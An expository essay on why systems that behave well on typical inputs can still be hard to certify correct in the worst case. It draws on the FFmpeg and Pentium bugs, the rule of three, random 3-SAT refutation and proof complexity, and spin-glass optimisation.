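# Why easy typical compliance can coexist with hard worst-case guarantees

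## What testing shows and what a guarantee requires

Software, computer chips and machine-learning models can behave correctly on nearly every input they receive even when nobody can show that they do so on all of them. Testing measures how often a system behaves correctly, but a guarantee requires an argument that also covers untested inputs. Such an argument can take far more work than the tests, or be impossible to produce.

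Even extensive testing can miss a flaw, as it did in FFmpeg, the open-source library that decodes video in most browsers, phones and streaming services. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, count FFmpeg among the most thoroughly tested software projects in the world. Much of that testing is fuzzing, in which researchers feed the program millions of randomly generated files and watch for crashes. Yet Claude Mythos Preview, a language model made by Anthropic, found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for the common H.264 video format. The decoder divides each frame into numbered slices and reserves the number 65,535 to mark positions that belong to no slice. Real video uses a handful of slices per frame, far fewer than 65,535. But in a frame built with 65,536 slices, a real slice gets the reserved number, and the program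 writes outside its memory and crashes. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem, according to an Anthropic figure reported by PiunikaWeb (2026).

The code passed every test that exercised it but still failed on an input an attacker could build. Is that an accident of one library, or do systems that behave well in everyday use also tend to be hard to prove correct?

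### Typical behaviour, worst cases and certificates

Typical behaviour is what a system does on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution, such as the videos people upload in a given month. A worst-case guarantee must hold for every input in a stated set, however unlikely.

A system's failure probability, the chance that it fails on one random input, can depend heavily on the distribution of inputs, as the division flaw in Intel's Pentium processor showed in 1994. The chip looked up the digits of each quotient in a table, and five entries in the table were wrong. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, puts the error rate at one in nine billion for operands drawn uniformly at random. Microprocessor Report (1994) noted that this rate agreed with more than a trillion test cases run by Intel. Intel estimated that an average user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, which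 at that rate amounts to roughly 900 random divisions a day. The estimate was weak because it assumed that people divide random numbers. When Pratt started from the number 1 and applied random arithmetic to the results, a division error turned up every few minutes. When he divided small whole numbers from which a millionth had been subtracted (4.999999 in place of 5, say), one division in 400 came out wrong by at least one part in a million. That failure rate is more than twenty million times the rate for uniformly random operands, on the same chip with the same flaw.

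A certificate is a piece of evidence, quick to check, that proves a claim about one given system or instance. The numbers 4,195,835 and 3,145,727 certify that the Pentium sometimes divides wrongly. The hardware designer Tim Coe found that the chip gets their quotient wrong by about one part in 16,000, and anyone can confirm the error by hand. No single division can certify that the chip always divides correctly, and even a billion correct quotients prove only that those quotients are correct. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) made this point about programs in general, holding that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none.

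The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* discusses an exception Dijkstra allowed, which is that a tester can try every input if the set of inputs is finite. The Pentium's division error shows how quickly a finite set can become too large to test. The error depends only on the significant digits of the two operands, not on their exponents (the powers of two that set their size). In single precision, the chip's shorter number format, Pratt counts about 7 × 10^13 combinations of those digits. The chip did about two million divisions a second, so one processor could try them all in a little over a year. In double precision there are about 2 × 10^31 combinations, and the same processor would need about 3 × 10^17 years.

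Pratt shows that the division method works for all operands as long as each table entry keeps the running remainder within a fixed band. The table has 534 cells in Pratt's reconstruction. Checking every cell takes hardly any time and covers all 10^31 operand combinations without performing a division. On the flawed Pentium, the check fails at exactly the five bad entries. If every cell passes, the check certifies a worst-case guarantee. This is possible because the division method has a regular structure that can be used in a proof.

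Certification means producing a certificate by a method that never certifies a false claim. This condition, called soundness, is stricter than accuracy. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, point out that a model's average accuracy gives no guarantee for any fixed input. They propose training models to prove each answer to a separate verification algorithm. The model needs to succeed only on most inputs, but the verifier must be sound on all of them, meaning that no model, however it was trained, can make it accept a wrong answer. A verifier can be sound simply by rejecting everything, so the difficulty is in also accepting a useful share of the true claims.

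Checking proofs by hand is not a sound method. Pratt warns that a hand-checked proof can be worse than none, because it makes a machine-checked one look unnecessary. Tests based on the same reasoning can repeat its mistakes. For example, an engineer who believes a table entry is unreachable will not write a test to reach it. In *Intel's $475 million error*, Shirriff (2024) traced the fault in the Pentium's division table to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition, although Intel blamed a script that had copied the table incorrectly. The definition left out 16 entries, but 11 of those omissions have no effect.

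### The rule of three

Clean tests do still establish something, and a short calculation gives the amount. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each input, and a tester draws n inputs independently. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure probability is p ≈ 3/n.

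Statisticians call this the rule of three. It appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug-safety specialists still use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant has had. The statistician James Hanley popularized it in a 1983 paper. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later urged that paper on surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of uneventful operations as proof that a technique is safe.

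After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. After 10,000, it is about 0.03%. (The exact values are 0.2991% and 0.02995%.) Whether 0.03% is low enough depends on the use. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would fail about 300 times daily, yet it would have had about one chance in twenty of passing all 10,000 tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

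The 95% describes the testing procedure. If the true failure probability were above 3/n, n trials would show at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular system's failure probability is below the bound. Assigning that probability requires a prior judgement about the system, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for making that judgement openly instead of relying on a conservative-looking bound.

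The derivation also leans on several assumptions that are easy to break:

- **Independence.** If a tester writes 100 test cases and makes 100 trivial variants of each, the 10,000 trials may carry little more information than 100 would. In the extreme case, where the variants of a test all pass or fail together, the honest bound is 3%.
- **The same distribution in testing and in use.** The Pentium's error rate on random operands was no guide to its error rate on near-whole numbers.
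- **An unchanged system.** The mistake behind the FFmpeg flaw dates from 2003, but as Carlini and colleagues recount, it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. Clean runs from before 2010 were runs of a different program.
- **Failures that the tester would notice.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before reading anything into a count of zero. A fuzzer that watches only for crashes will count a garbled picture as a pass.

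Even when all of them hold, the bound never reaches zero. How low it must be before testing can stop is a separate decision that depends on how much harm a failure would do.

### Short proofs, and claims that may lack them

A failing input is a short certificate that a system can fail. Computer scientists usually use logic formulas to study whether a system that never fails always has a short certificate of that. In the problem called 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether the formula has a satisfying assignment, which is a choice of true or false for each variable that makes every clause true. An engineer can translate a digital circuit, together with the condition "the output is wrong", into a formula of this kind. A satisfying assignment then contains a failing input, and if no satisfying assignment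 exists, the circuit never fails.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, "Does this formula have a satisfying assignment?" is in NP because the assignment is the certificate. coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "no" has such a certificate, such as "Does this formula have no satisfying assignment?"

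An engineer wants to certify the "yes" answers to that last question, but they may have no short certificates. One can always prove that a formula is unsatisfiable by listing every assignment and a clause it breaks, but with 100 variables the list has about 10^30 lines. Some unsatisfiable formulas have much shorter proofs, but a sound proof system can have short proofs for all of them only if NP equals coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that it does, though nobody has settled the question. Even when a short proof exists, somebody still has to find it. Both problems would disappear in principle if P equalled NP, which is also an open question.

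Many results rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that run in roughly 2^(n · log log n / √log n) steps. These algorithms count satisfying assignments, so they also detect when a formula has none. The refutation changes little in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that its algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result brings nothing new for other hard problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many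 variables. A weaker conjecture from 1990 has not been refuted. It rules out any algorithm whose exponent is a fixed power of the input length smaller than one, and Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many of the old hardness results follow from it with only slightly smaller exponents.

### Three obstacles

People who say that a system is "hard to guarantee" can mean quite different things by it.

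The obstacle may be statistical, because there are too few samples. Lowering the rule-of-three bound to one in nine billion takes 27 billion trials without a failure. A Pentium can do that many divisions in under four hours, provided something else supplies the right answers to compare against, but surgeons could never perform that many operations. More money and time help with this obstacle, though mathematicians can prove limits on what any tester who sees only inputs and outputs can learn.

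The obstacle to a guarantee may be computational, in which case more samples don't help. Li, Ren and Zhong (2026) discuss an unusually clear example in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator*. Take a circuit that turns n input bits into a longer output, say n + 100 bits. It can produce at most 2^n different outputs, so a random string of n + 100 bits has at most one chance in 2^100 of being among them. We know this from counting, without running a test. Yet deciding whether the circuit can produce a particular string is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. An input that produces the string proves that it is an output, but there may be no short proof that a string is not an output. The same pattern has slowed progress in circuit theory for decades. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost every function of n bits needs a circuit with on the order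 of 2^n/n gates, but the best proven lower bound for explicitly described functions is still only slightly above 3n.

The obstacle may also be an opponent who chooses the inputs. Real videos almost never contain a frame with 65,536 slices, so FFmpeg's chance of failing on ordinary files was practically zero, but that gave no protection against an attacker who could construct such a frame on purpose. Security against an attacker depends on whether a failing input exists and how much work it takes to find one. Computational difficulty can help the defender, because the attacker has to search too, but only until someone has a better search tool.

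### A claim that could be wrong

These observations suggest, but do not establish, a general rule that guarantees are hardest to get in the regimes where a system typically behaves best. When failures are rare, testers seldom see one and learn little about where others might be, and anyone who wants a guarantee has to rule out a very small set of failures in a very large space of possibilities.

The random strings above show that good behaviour and hard certification can occur together. The rule makes the stronger prediction that they will, and the Pentium is evidence against it. With the five entries corrected, the chip's division algorithm is right on all operands, and a check of 534 cells proves it. If easily checked certificates regularly accompany good behaviour, the rule is false, and the difficulty of certification must come from something else, perhaps from a lack of the structure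 that made the division table so easy to check.

Complexity theorists have not settled a related question, whether problems that are easy on average must also be easy in the worst case. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) study it in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* for the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problems that contains both NP and coNP. The best known result, which Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021, is that if every problem in the family is easy on average, then each has a worst-case algorithm running in time 2^(O(n/log n)), which is faster than brute force but far slower than polynomial time. Goldberg and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "easy on average". A zero-error algorithm may give up on a small share of inputs but never answers wrongly, while a heuristic with two-sided error may answer that share wrongly without any sign of it. A tester who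 records only the success rate could find the two equally good, but only the zero-error algorithm gives individual answers that a user can rely on.

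## Random 3-SAT: almost certainly unsolvable, hard to prove so

Random logic formulas make a good first case because a short calculation gives their typical behaviour without any testing. A 3-SAT clause joins three literals with "or", where each literal is a variable or its negation. In a random formula with n variables and m clauses, each clause contains three different variables chosen at random, each negated with probability one half. The ratio m/n is the clause density.

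We can treat a formula as the system under examination and each assignment of true or false to all its variables as an input. The system behaves correctly on an assignment that violates at least one clause and fails on one that satisfies every clause. Engineers use formulas this way when they encode "the circuit's output is wrong", since a satisfying assignment then describes a fault. The guarantee they want is a refutation, a proof that no satisfying assignment exists.

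### Counting the failures

A clause fails only when all three of its literals are false, which is one of eight equally likely patterns. A fixed assignment therefore satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, and satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. Since there are 2^n assignments, the expected number of satisfying assignments is

2^n × (7/8)^m

The probability that a formula has at least one satisfying assignment is at most the expected number of such assignments, so the same expression bounds the probability of a failure anywhere. This first-moment bound falls below 1 once the clause density passes ln 2 / ln(8/7), about 5.19. Above that density, it shrinks exponentially as n grows.

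With n = 100 variables and m = 600 clauses, a density of 6, there are about 1.27 × 10^30 assignments, and each satisfies a random formula with probability 1.6 × 10^-35. The expected number of satisfying assignments is the product, 2 × 10^-5, so at most about 2 in 100,000 such formulas are satisfiable.

Testing would give far weaker evidence. Suppose a tester tries a billion random assignments on one of these formulas and none satisfies it. By the rule of three, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most three in a billion assignments satisfy the formula, but that could still be almost 4 × 10^21 assignments.

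### The threshold and the solvers

Formulas stop being satisfiable well before density 5.19. The cavity method, a statistical physics technique that lacks a full mathematical justification, puts the threshold at about 4.267. In *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, Vorobyev (2026) proved that almost every large formula at density 4.268 is unsatisfiable. He formalised the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Earlier work had lowered the upper bound from 5.191 to 4.4898. The lower bound he cites is only 3.52 and comes from analysing algorithms that find satisfying assignments.

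Until 2026, nobody had proved that random 3-SAT has one fixed threshold. Ehud Friedgut showed in 1999 that the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is abrupt, but his theorem allowed its location to drift as n grew. Gamarnik (2026) reports in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* that Carenini (2026) proved that the threshold is fixed, and that OpenAI's model proved it again shortly afterwards. Gamarnik rewrote the second proof for human readers.

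A central idea in that proof is the frozen variable, which takes the same value in every satisfying assignment. Adding a clause makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable exactly when all three of the clause's variables are frozen at values that make its literals false. If f of the n variables are frozen, about (f/(2n))^3 of random clauses have this effect. With half the variables frozen, that is about one clause in 64.

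At densities between 4.267 and 5.19, the average number of satisfying assignments is a poor guide to a typical formula. With 1,000 variables and a density of 4.5, the average is about 10^40, although nearly every large formula at that density has none. The average is this high because the few satisfiable formulas have so many satisfying assignments.

Solver times also change around the threshold. The classic solvers are Davis–Putnam procedures, which set one variable at a time, follow the immediate consequences, and back up when they reach a contradiction. In *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF Formulas*, Beame, Karp and colleagues describe experiments in which these solvers ran quickly at low densities, slowed sharply at the threshold, and sped up again beyond it. Well below the threshold, satisfying assignments are plentiful and a solver soon finds one. Far above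 it, the solver reaches contradictions after setting only a few variables.

Experimenters draw this "easy-hard-easy" curve for a fixed number of variables, so it can give the mistaken impression that refutation is difficult only at the threshold. At any fixed density above the threshold, the running time of these solvers still grows exponentially with n, though Beame and colleagues proved that the growth rate declines gradually as the density rises. A solver can refute the 100-variable formula at density 6 in moments, but that doesn't mean it can refute a formula with 100,000 variables at the same density.

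### Why near-certainty is not a certificate

Suppose an engineer has a particular formula with 100 variables and 600 clauses. It either has a satisfying assignment or doesn't. The figure of 2 in 100,000 doesn't prove which, because it describes the procedure that draws formulas, and its calculation doesn't depend on which clauses this formula contains.

A program that prints "unsatisfiable" without reading its input would be right on at least 99,998 of every 100,000 random formulas of this size. It would be wrong on a formula that someone made satisfiable by picking a secret assignment and discarding every clause it violates. Choosing the negations carefully can make such a planted formula hard to tell from a random one, a technique called quiet planting.

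In *Easily refutable subformulas of large random 3CNF formulas*, Feige and Ofek (2007) define certification in a way that excludes the lazy program. A certification algorithm may answer only "has the property" or "don't know", and it must be sound on every input, meaning that it never answers "has the property" when the input lacks it. The algorithm is complete for a distribution if it answers "has the property" on almost every input drawn from that distribution, so it may still answer "don't know" on the rare exceptions.

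Proving more about the distribution doesn't settle whether a particular formula is satisfiable. Vorobyev's theorem is as certain as a computer check can make it, but a given formula at density 4.268 could still be one of the rare satisfiable ones.

### Long proofs

Most practical solvers rely on resolution, a rule that combines two clauses into a third. From "A or x" and "B or not x" it derives "A or B", because A must hold if x is false and B must hold if x is true. A resolution refutation proves a formula unsatisfiable by repeating this step until it derives the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. Anyone can check the steps one by one. *New Spectral Algorithms for Refuting Smoothed k-SAT*, a survey, describes such derivations as integral to modern solvers. Beame and colleagues note that a Davis–Putnam run on an unsatisfiable formula converts into a resolution proof no larger than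 the run itself. So if every resolution proof for a formula is long, a Davis–Putnam solver will be slow on it, however it chooses which variable to set next.

Václav Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that for every fixed density above the threshold, there is a constant κ > 0 such that almost every random formula needs a resolution proof with at least 2^(κn) clauses.

A random formula's unsatisfiability is hard to prove because the contradiction is spread across many clauses. In any small group of clauses, many variables occur in only one clause of the group. Setting such a variable to satisfy its clause doesn't affect the other clauses in the group, so every small group is satisfiable. The contradiction appears only when a large part of the formula is taken together, and a resolution proof has to carry information about that part from line to line.

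A solver also cannot split the formula into nearly separate pieces. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) includes a short proof of this for almost every random formula at any density above 3. Any division of the variables into two groups, each with at least a third of them, leaves at least a third of the clauses with variables in both groups.

Chvátal and Szemerédi's constant κ shrinks so fast with density that their bound becomes trivial once the number of clauses grows slightly faster than linearly. Beame and colleagues proved a bound that weakens much more slowly. They showed that the shortest resolution proof has size between 2^(n/Δ^(4+ε)) and 2^(n/Δ), where Δ is the density, ε is any small positive number, and constant factors in the exponents are omitted. According to Feige and Ofek, Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson later showed that resolution proofs remain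 exponentially long for formulas with n^(1.5−ε) clauses, far above the threshold.

In k-DNF resolution, a richer proof system, each line can join groups of literals with "or", and each group can join up to k literals with "and". In *Random 3-CNF formulas are hard for k-DNF resolution* (2026), Carenini proved that this system also needs exponentially many lines, at least 2^(n^δ) for some fixed δ > 0, with k as large as a constant times √log n. The result covers every constant density above 5.19, the same range in which the first-moment bound, a one-line counting argument, shows that almost all formulas are unsatisfiable.

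Less is known about cutting planes, a system that reasons with whole-number inequalities. In *Random Θ(log n)-CNFs are Hard for Cutting Planes*, Fleming, Pankratov and colleagues proved exponential lower bounds for random formulas whose clauses have about log n literals. Their method does not give such a bound for clauses with three literals.

These theorems show that solvers relying on particular kinds of proof must be slow, but a short proof of another kind could still exist. Uriel Feige proposed a broader assumption, now called Feige's hypothesis, that no polynomial-time algorithm can refute most random 3-SAT formulas with cn clauses, however large the constant c, without ever refuting a satisfiable one. If it is true, several optimisation problems have no efficient algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the best answer. One such problem is dividing a network into equal halves while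 cutting as few links as possible.

### How extra clauses help

Refutation gets easier as clause density increases. A method that works at a low density also works at a higher one, because it can ignore the extra clauses, but it can do better by using them.

Beame and colleagues analysed a simple method for refuting a formula with n variables and density Δ, which tries every assignment to the first 5n/Δ variables. Setting a variable shortens about half of the clauses containing it to two literals. At densities of 50 or more, there are almost always enough two-literal clauses to contradict one another, and a fast algorithm for two-literal formulas confirms the contradiction. With 1,000 variables, the method works through 2^50 cases at density 100 but only 2^10, or 1,024, at density 500. Feige and Ofek explain that with on the order of n^2 clauses, setting a single variable is enough. The solver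 sets it to true, refutes the resulting two-literal clauses, and then does the same with the variable set to false.

Spectral refutation needs far fewer clauses. It uses the eigenvalues of matrices built from the formula to limit how any assignment can behave. Feige and Ofek's version works on almost all formulas with cn^1.5 clauses, for a large enough constant c.

1. The algorithm counts how often each literal appears. In a random formula every variable appears about equally often with and without a negation, so any assignment makes on average about 3/2 literals true per clause.
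2. An eigenvalue calculation certifies that no assignment can make the three literals of a clause differ (one or two true, the rest false) in much more than 3/4 of the clauses.
3. Suppose a satisfying assignment exists, and let a1, a2 and a3 be the shares of clauses in which it makes one, two and three literals true. They add up to 1, and a1 + 2a2 + 3a3 is about 3/2. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives a2 + 2a3 ≈ 1/2. Step 2 makes a3 at least about 1/4, which leaves a2 close to zero. Almost every clause must therefore have an odd number of true literals.
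4. An odd number of true literals is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The algorithm pairs clauses that share their second and third literals and adds their equations. The shared literals cancel, and each pair leaves an equation between two literals.
5. A second eigenvalue calculation certifies that no assignment satisfies much more than half of these two-literal equations. But a satisfying assignment would have to satisfy nearly all of them, so there is none.

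The exponent 1.5 comes from step 4. There are about 4n^2 ordered pairs of literals that two clauses could share, so cn^1.5 clauses yield about c^2·n/8 matching pairs, which is enough for the last step when c is large. Far fewer clauses would yield too few matches.

Feige and Ofek also ran the method on a random formula with 50,000 variables and 27,335,932 clauses, a density of about 547, and refuted it. By the first-moment bound, a randomly drawn formula of that size has less than one chance in 10^1,500,000 of being satisfiable, so the refutation added nothing to practical confidence that it has no solution. It did prove that this particular formula has none, and the proof would hold even if the random number generator had been faulty or the person who supplied the clauses had been dishonest.

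A short certificate can also exist where nobody knows a fast way to find it. In *Witnesses for non-satisfiability of dense random 3CNF formulas*, Feige, Kim and Ofek showed that almost all formulas with a large constant times n^1.4 clauses have one. It combines an eigenvalue with many small sets of clauses, in each of which every variable appears an even number of times and the number of negations is odd. Adding the equations of step 4 over such a set gives 0 = 1, so any assignment breaks the odd-number rule in at least one of its clauses. With enough sets that don't overlap too much, every assignment breaks the rule in more clauses than a satisfying assignment could. A computer can check the certificate in polynomial time, but the paper's method for finding the sets takes time 2^(O(n^0.2 log n)).

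For a formula with a million variables, and leaving out constant factors, the densities compare as follows.

| Number of clauses | Density at n = 1,000,000 | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| 4.267n | 4.267 | Estimated threshold; no short certificates known just above it |
| n^1.4 | about 250 | Short certificates exist, but the known search for them is slow (Feige and colleagues) |
| n^1.5 | 1,000 | A spectral algorithm finds a certificate in polynomial time (Feige and Ofek) |
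| n^2 | 1,000,000 | Setting one variable both ways is enough (Feige and Ofek) |

### Trading time for clauses

With more computing time, algorithms can refute sparser formulas. Anderson, Manohar and Xu (2026), in *Certifiable Near-Optimality*, summarise two decades of work in one trade-off. For clauses with k literals, an algorithm that runs in time n^(O(l)) needs about

n × (n/l)^(k/2 − 1)

clauses, up to a constant and powers of log n. The parameter l measures effort. For k = 3 the required density is √(n/l), so halving the density multiplies l by four, and l sits in the exponent of the running time. With a million variables, density 1,000 needs an l of about 1, density 100 needs 100, and density 10 needs 10,000.

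Lower bounds on sum-of-squares proofs give evidence that known methods can't do much better. These proofs show that a quantity is never negative by writing it as a sum of squared polynomials. Applied to a formula, such a proof can cap the share of clauses that any assignment satisfies. The degree of the polynomials corresponds to l, and an algorithm can search all proofs of degree l in time n^(O(l)). In *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals*, Chan, d'Orsi and Xu (2026) credit Kothari, Mori, O'Donnell and Witmer with the matching lower bounds, which rule out low-degree proofs below the trade-off curve.

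Those lower bounds rely on a property of three-literal clauses. Four patterns make an odd number of the literals true (one true in any of three positions, or all three true), and each of them satisfies the clause. If one of these patterns is chosen at random, each literal is true half the time and any two literals are independent. Reasoning that uses a clause's literals only two at a time can't distinguish this from a random assignment, so it can't produce a contradiction.

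Anderson and colleagues call the lower bounds reasonable evidence that current refutation algorithms are close to the best possible, since sum-of-squares proofs capture those algorithms. The lower bounds don't rule out short certificates of other kinds. At n^1.4 clauses, they exclude constant-degree sum-of-squares proofs, but the certificates that Feige, Kim and Ofek found still exist.

Above the threshold, random 3-SAT runs counter to the general rule proposed earlier, that guarantees are hardest to get where a system typically behaves best. Raising the density makes a satisfying assignment less likely to exist and a certificate of unsatisfiability easier to compute. The margin, meaning the share of clauses that even the best assignment violates, grows with density. It rises from near zero just above the threshold toward 1/8 at high density, where no assignment can satisfy much more than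 the 7/8 of clauses that random guessing satisfies. Certification is hard for formulas that are only barely unsatisfiable. Still, over a wide range of densities, formulas are almost certainly unsatisfiable but lack a known certificate. For example, a million-variable formula at density 50 is almost certainly unsatisfiable, but no known efficient method proves it.

### Certificates for formulas that are only partly random

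The best algorithms for search and refutation have nearly the same trade-off between running time and number of clauses, even though search needs a formula with a satisfying assignment and refutation needs one without. Anderson and colleagues found that, with a few exceptions, known algorithms of both kinds can output an assignment together with a certificate that no other assignment satisfies a noticeably larger share of the clauses.

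For a dense random formula, an easy procedure finds an assignment that satisfies 7/8 of the clauses, and a refutation algorithm certifies that no assignment satisfies many more. For a planted formula, a search algorithm finds an assignment that satisfies every clause, so no further certificate is needed. Combined, these algorithms also handle mixtures of the two kinds of formula. If a fifth of the clauses have random negations and the rest agree with a planted assignment, the best assignment satisfies about 97.5% of the clauses, and the combined algorithms find such an assignment and certify that it is nearly the best.

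This statement is about existing algorithms and does not prove that an efficient search method always yields an efficient refutation method. Anderson and colleagues describe exceptions. Some refutation algorithms prove only that every assignment violates at least, say, 1% of the clauses when the true minimum is closer to 12.5%. That proves the formula is unsatisfiable but leaves unknown the largest share of clauses that can be satisfied. Conversely, if an assignment satisfies 99.5% of the clauses, a certificate that it is within 1% of the best possible does not show whether the formula is satisfiable.

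Real formulas are rarely random, so it matters how much randomness the certificates need. In the semirandom formulas that Anderson and colleagues study, the variables in each clause are chosen at random, but an adversary who has seen those choices decides which variables to negate. Their algorithm needs about as many clauses as it would for fully random formulas. It outputs an assignment and an upper limit on the share of clauses any assignment can satisfy. The limit is correct for every formula. Randomness affects only how close the assignment comes to the limit, and the gap is about 1/√l for a running time of n^(O(l)). If the adversary may also replace a small fraction δ of the clauses, a variant of the algorithm certifies its answer to within a constant multiple of δ.

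Earlier algorithms handled the opposite case, in which the adversary chooses the variables in each clause and the negations are random. Even a little randomness in the negations helps. The survey of smoothed 3-SAT covers arbitrary formulas in which each negation is flipped with a small probability, such as 0.01. Spectral algorithms refute almost all of these formulas when they have about n^1.5·log n clauses.

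Anderson and colleagues conclude from the two arrangements that the worst-case hardness of 3-SAT comes from the combination of variable choice and negations. An adversary who controls only one of them can't build the worst formulas. A modest amount of randomness in a system's structure might therefore greatly help someone who must certify it, provided that the randomness is real and the formula is dense enough.

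### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many computer scientists would have cited the Exponential Time Hypothesis as evidence that 3-SAT is hard. Lance Fortnow explains on the blog Computational Complexity that OpenAI's refutation of the hypothesis covers clauses of any fixed length, and that the version checked in Lean has a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a similar algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input.

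For large enough n, such an algorithm refutes random formulas of constant density faster than any resolution-based solver can, because every resolution proof has at least 2^(κn) clauses. This lower bound doesn't apply to the algorithm, which counts satisfying assignments without producing a resolution proof.

The saving is tiny at ordinary sizes. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent n · log log n / √log n would be 0.97n for a million variables, compared with n for trying every assignment. The real constants are much worse. By Szeider's calculation, mentioned earlier, they make the algorithm try every assignment on any formula that fits in a computer.

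The lower bounds for resolution, k-DNF resolution, cutting planes and sum-of-squares proofs still hold, because they are theorems about the size or degree of proofs and don't rely on the hypothesis or any other unproved assumption. Feige's hypothesis is also not refuted, because it concerns polynomial-time algorithms and the new algorithm is far slower.

The new algorithm takes subexponential time to refute worst-case formulas with about n^(k−1) clauses of k literals, or n^2 clauses when k is 3. This removes the support for a claim in the survey of smoothed 3-SAT that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger form of the conjecture that P differs from NP, rules out subexponential refutation even for formulas with that many clauses.

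Feige's hypothesis is now the main unproved assumption behind the belief that sparse random formulas are hard to refute. The evidence for it is lower bounds for particular kinds of proof and the failure, over decades, to find a fast algorithm. People had also failed for decades to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the lack of a fast algorithm deserves less weight as evidence than it did before October 2026.

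## Spin glasses and random matrices: finding the best is easy, proving it best is hard

In random 3-SAT, the best known algorithms for search and for refutation need roughly the same number of clauses. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem, by contrast, an efficient algorithm can find a solution arbitrarily close to the best, but no known efficient method can prove that a much better one doesn't exist.

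David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick introduced the problem in 1975 as a model of spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms pull one another in conflicting directions. An equivalent puzzle is to split n people into two camps. For each pair of people i and j, a random number W_ij is positive if they want to be together and negative if they want to be apart. Give everyone in one camp the value 1/√n and everyone in the other −1/√n, and call the resulting list of values x a sign vector. Its score is

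x'Wx = the sum of W_ij · x_i · x_j over all i and j

and the task is to find the sign vector with the highest score. The matrix W is symmetric, and its off-diagonal entries are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1/n.

A tester who tries random sign vectors learns almost nothing about the highest score. Random vectors score close to zero, with a standard deviation of about √(2/n), or 0.045 for 1,000 people. The highest score is about 1.5, more than 30 standard deviations away.

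### Bounds from below and from above

A search algorithm that outputs a sign vector also proves a lower bound on the maximum, because anyone can compute the vector's score. A certifier outputs a number that no sign vector's score exceeds. Therefore

score found by search ≤ true maximum ≤ certified bound

*Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein, 2019) requires a certified upper bound to hold for every symmetric matrix but to be close to the maximum only for typical random ones.

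The simplest certificate is the largest eigenvalue of W, which is the highest score any vector of length 1 can reach, sign vector or not. A computer can calculate it quickly, and for large random matrices it is about 2.

The top eigenvector reaches this score, and keeping only the sign of each of its entries is a simple search method. Because the eigenvector points in a random direction, on average 2/π of the rounded vector's squared length lies along it. The contributions of the other eigenvectors cancel out, so the rounded vector scores 2 × 2/π, or about 1.273.

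The true maximum is about 1.526. That number comes from a formula that the physicist Giorgio Parisi proposed in 1979 and the mathematician Michel Talagrand later proved.

*Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Montanari, 2018) gave an algorithm that, for any ε > 0, finds a sign vector scoring at least 1 − ε times the maximum. It takes C(ε)·n² steps and succeeds with probability approaching one as n grows. The algorithm works with real numbers in place of signs, repeatedly multiplying them by W and adjusting each one slightly, then converts them to signs at the end.

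Montanari's proof assumed a conjecture from physics called full replica symmetry breaking. Roughly, the conjecture is that for any overlap (degree of similarity) between 0 and 1, some pair of near-best sign vectors has approximately that overlap. Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved it at every temperature below the critical one. Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*, then proved it at zero temperature, where Parisi's formula describes the maximum itself. ChatGPT 5.6 wrote the proofs in Chen's paper. As Chen points out, the two theorems verify the assumptions behind Montanari's algorithm and a later version of it, so the search result no longer depends on a conjecture.

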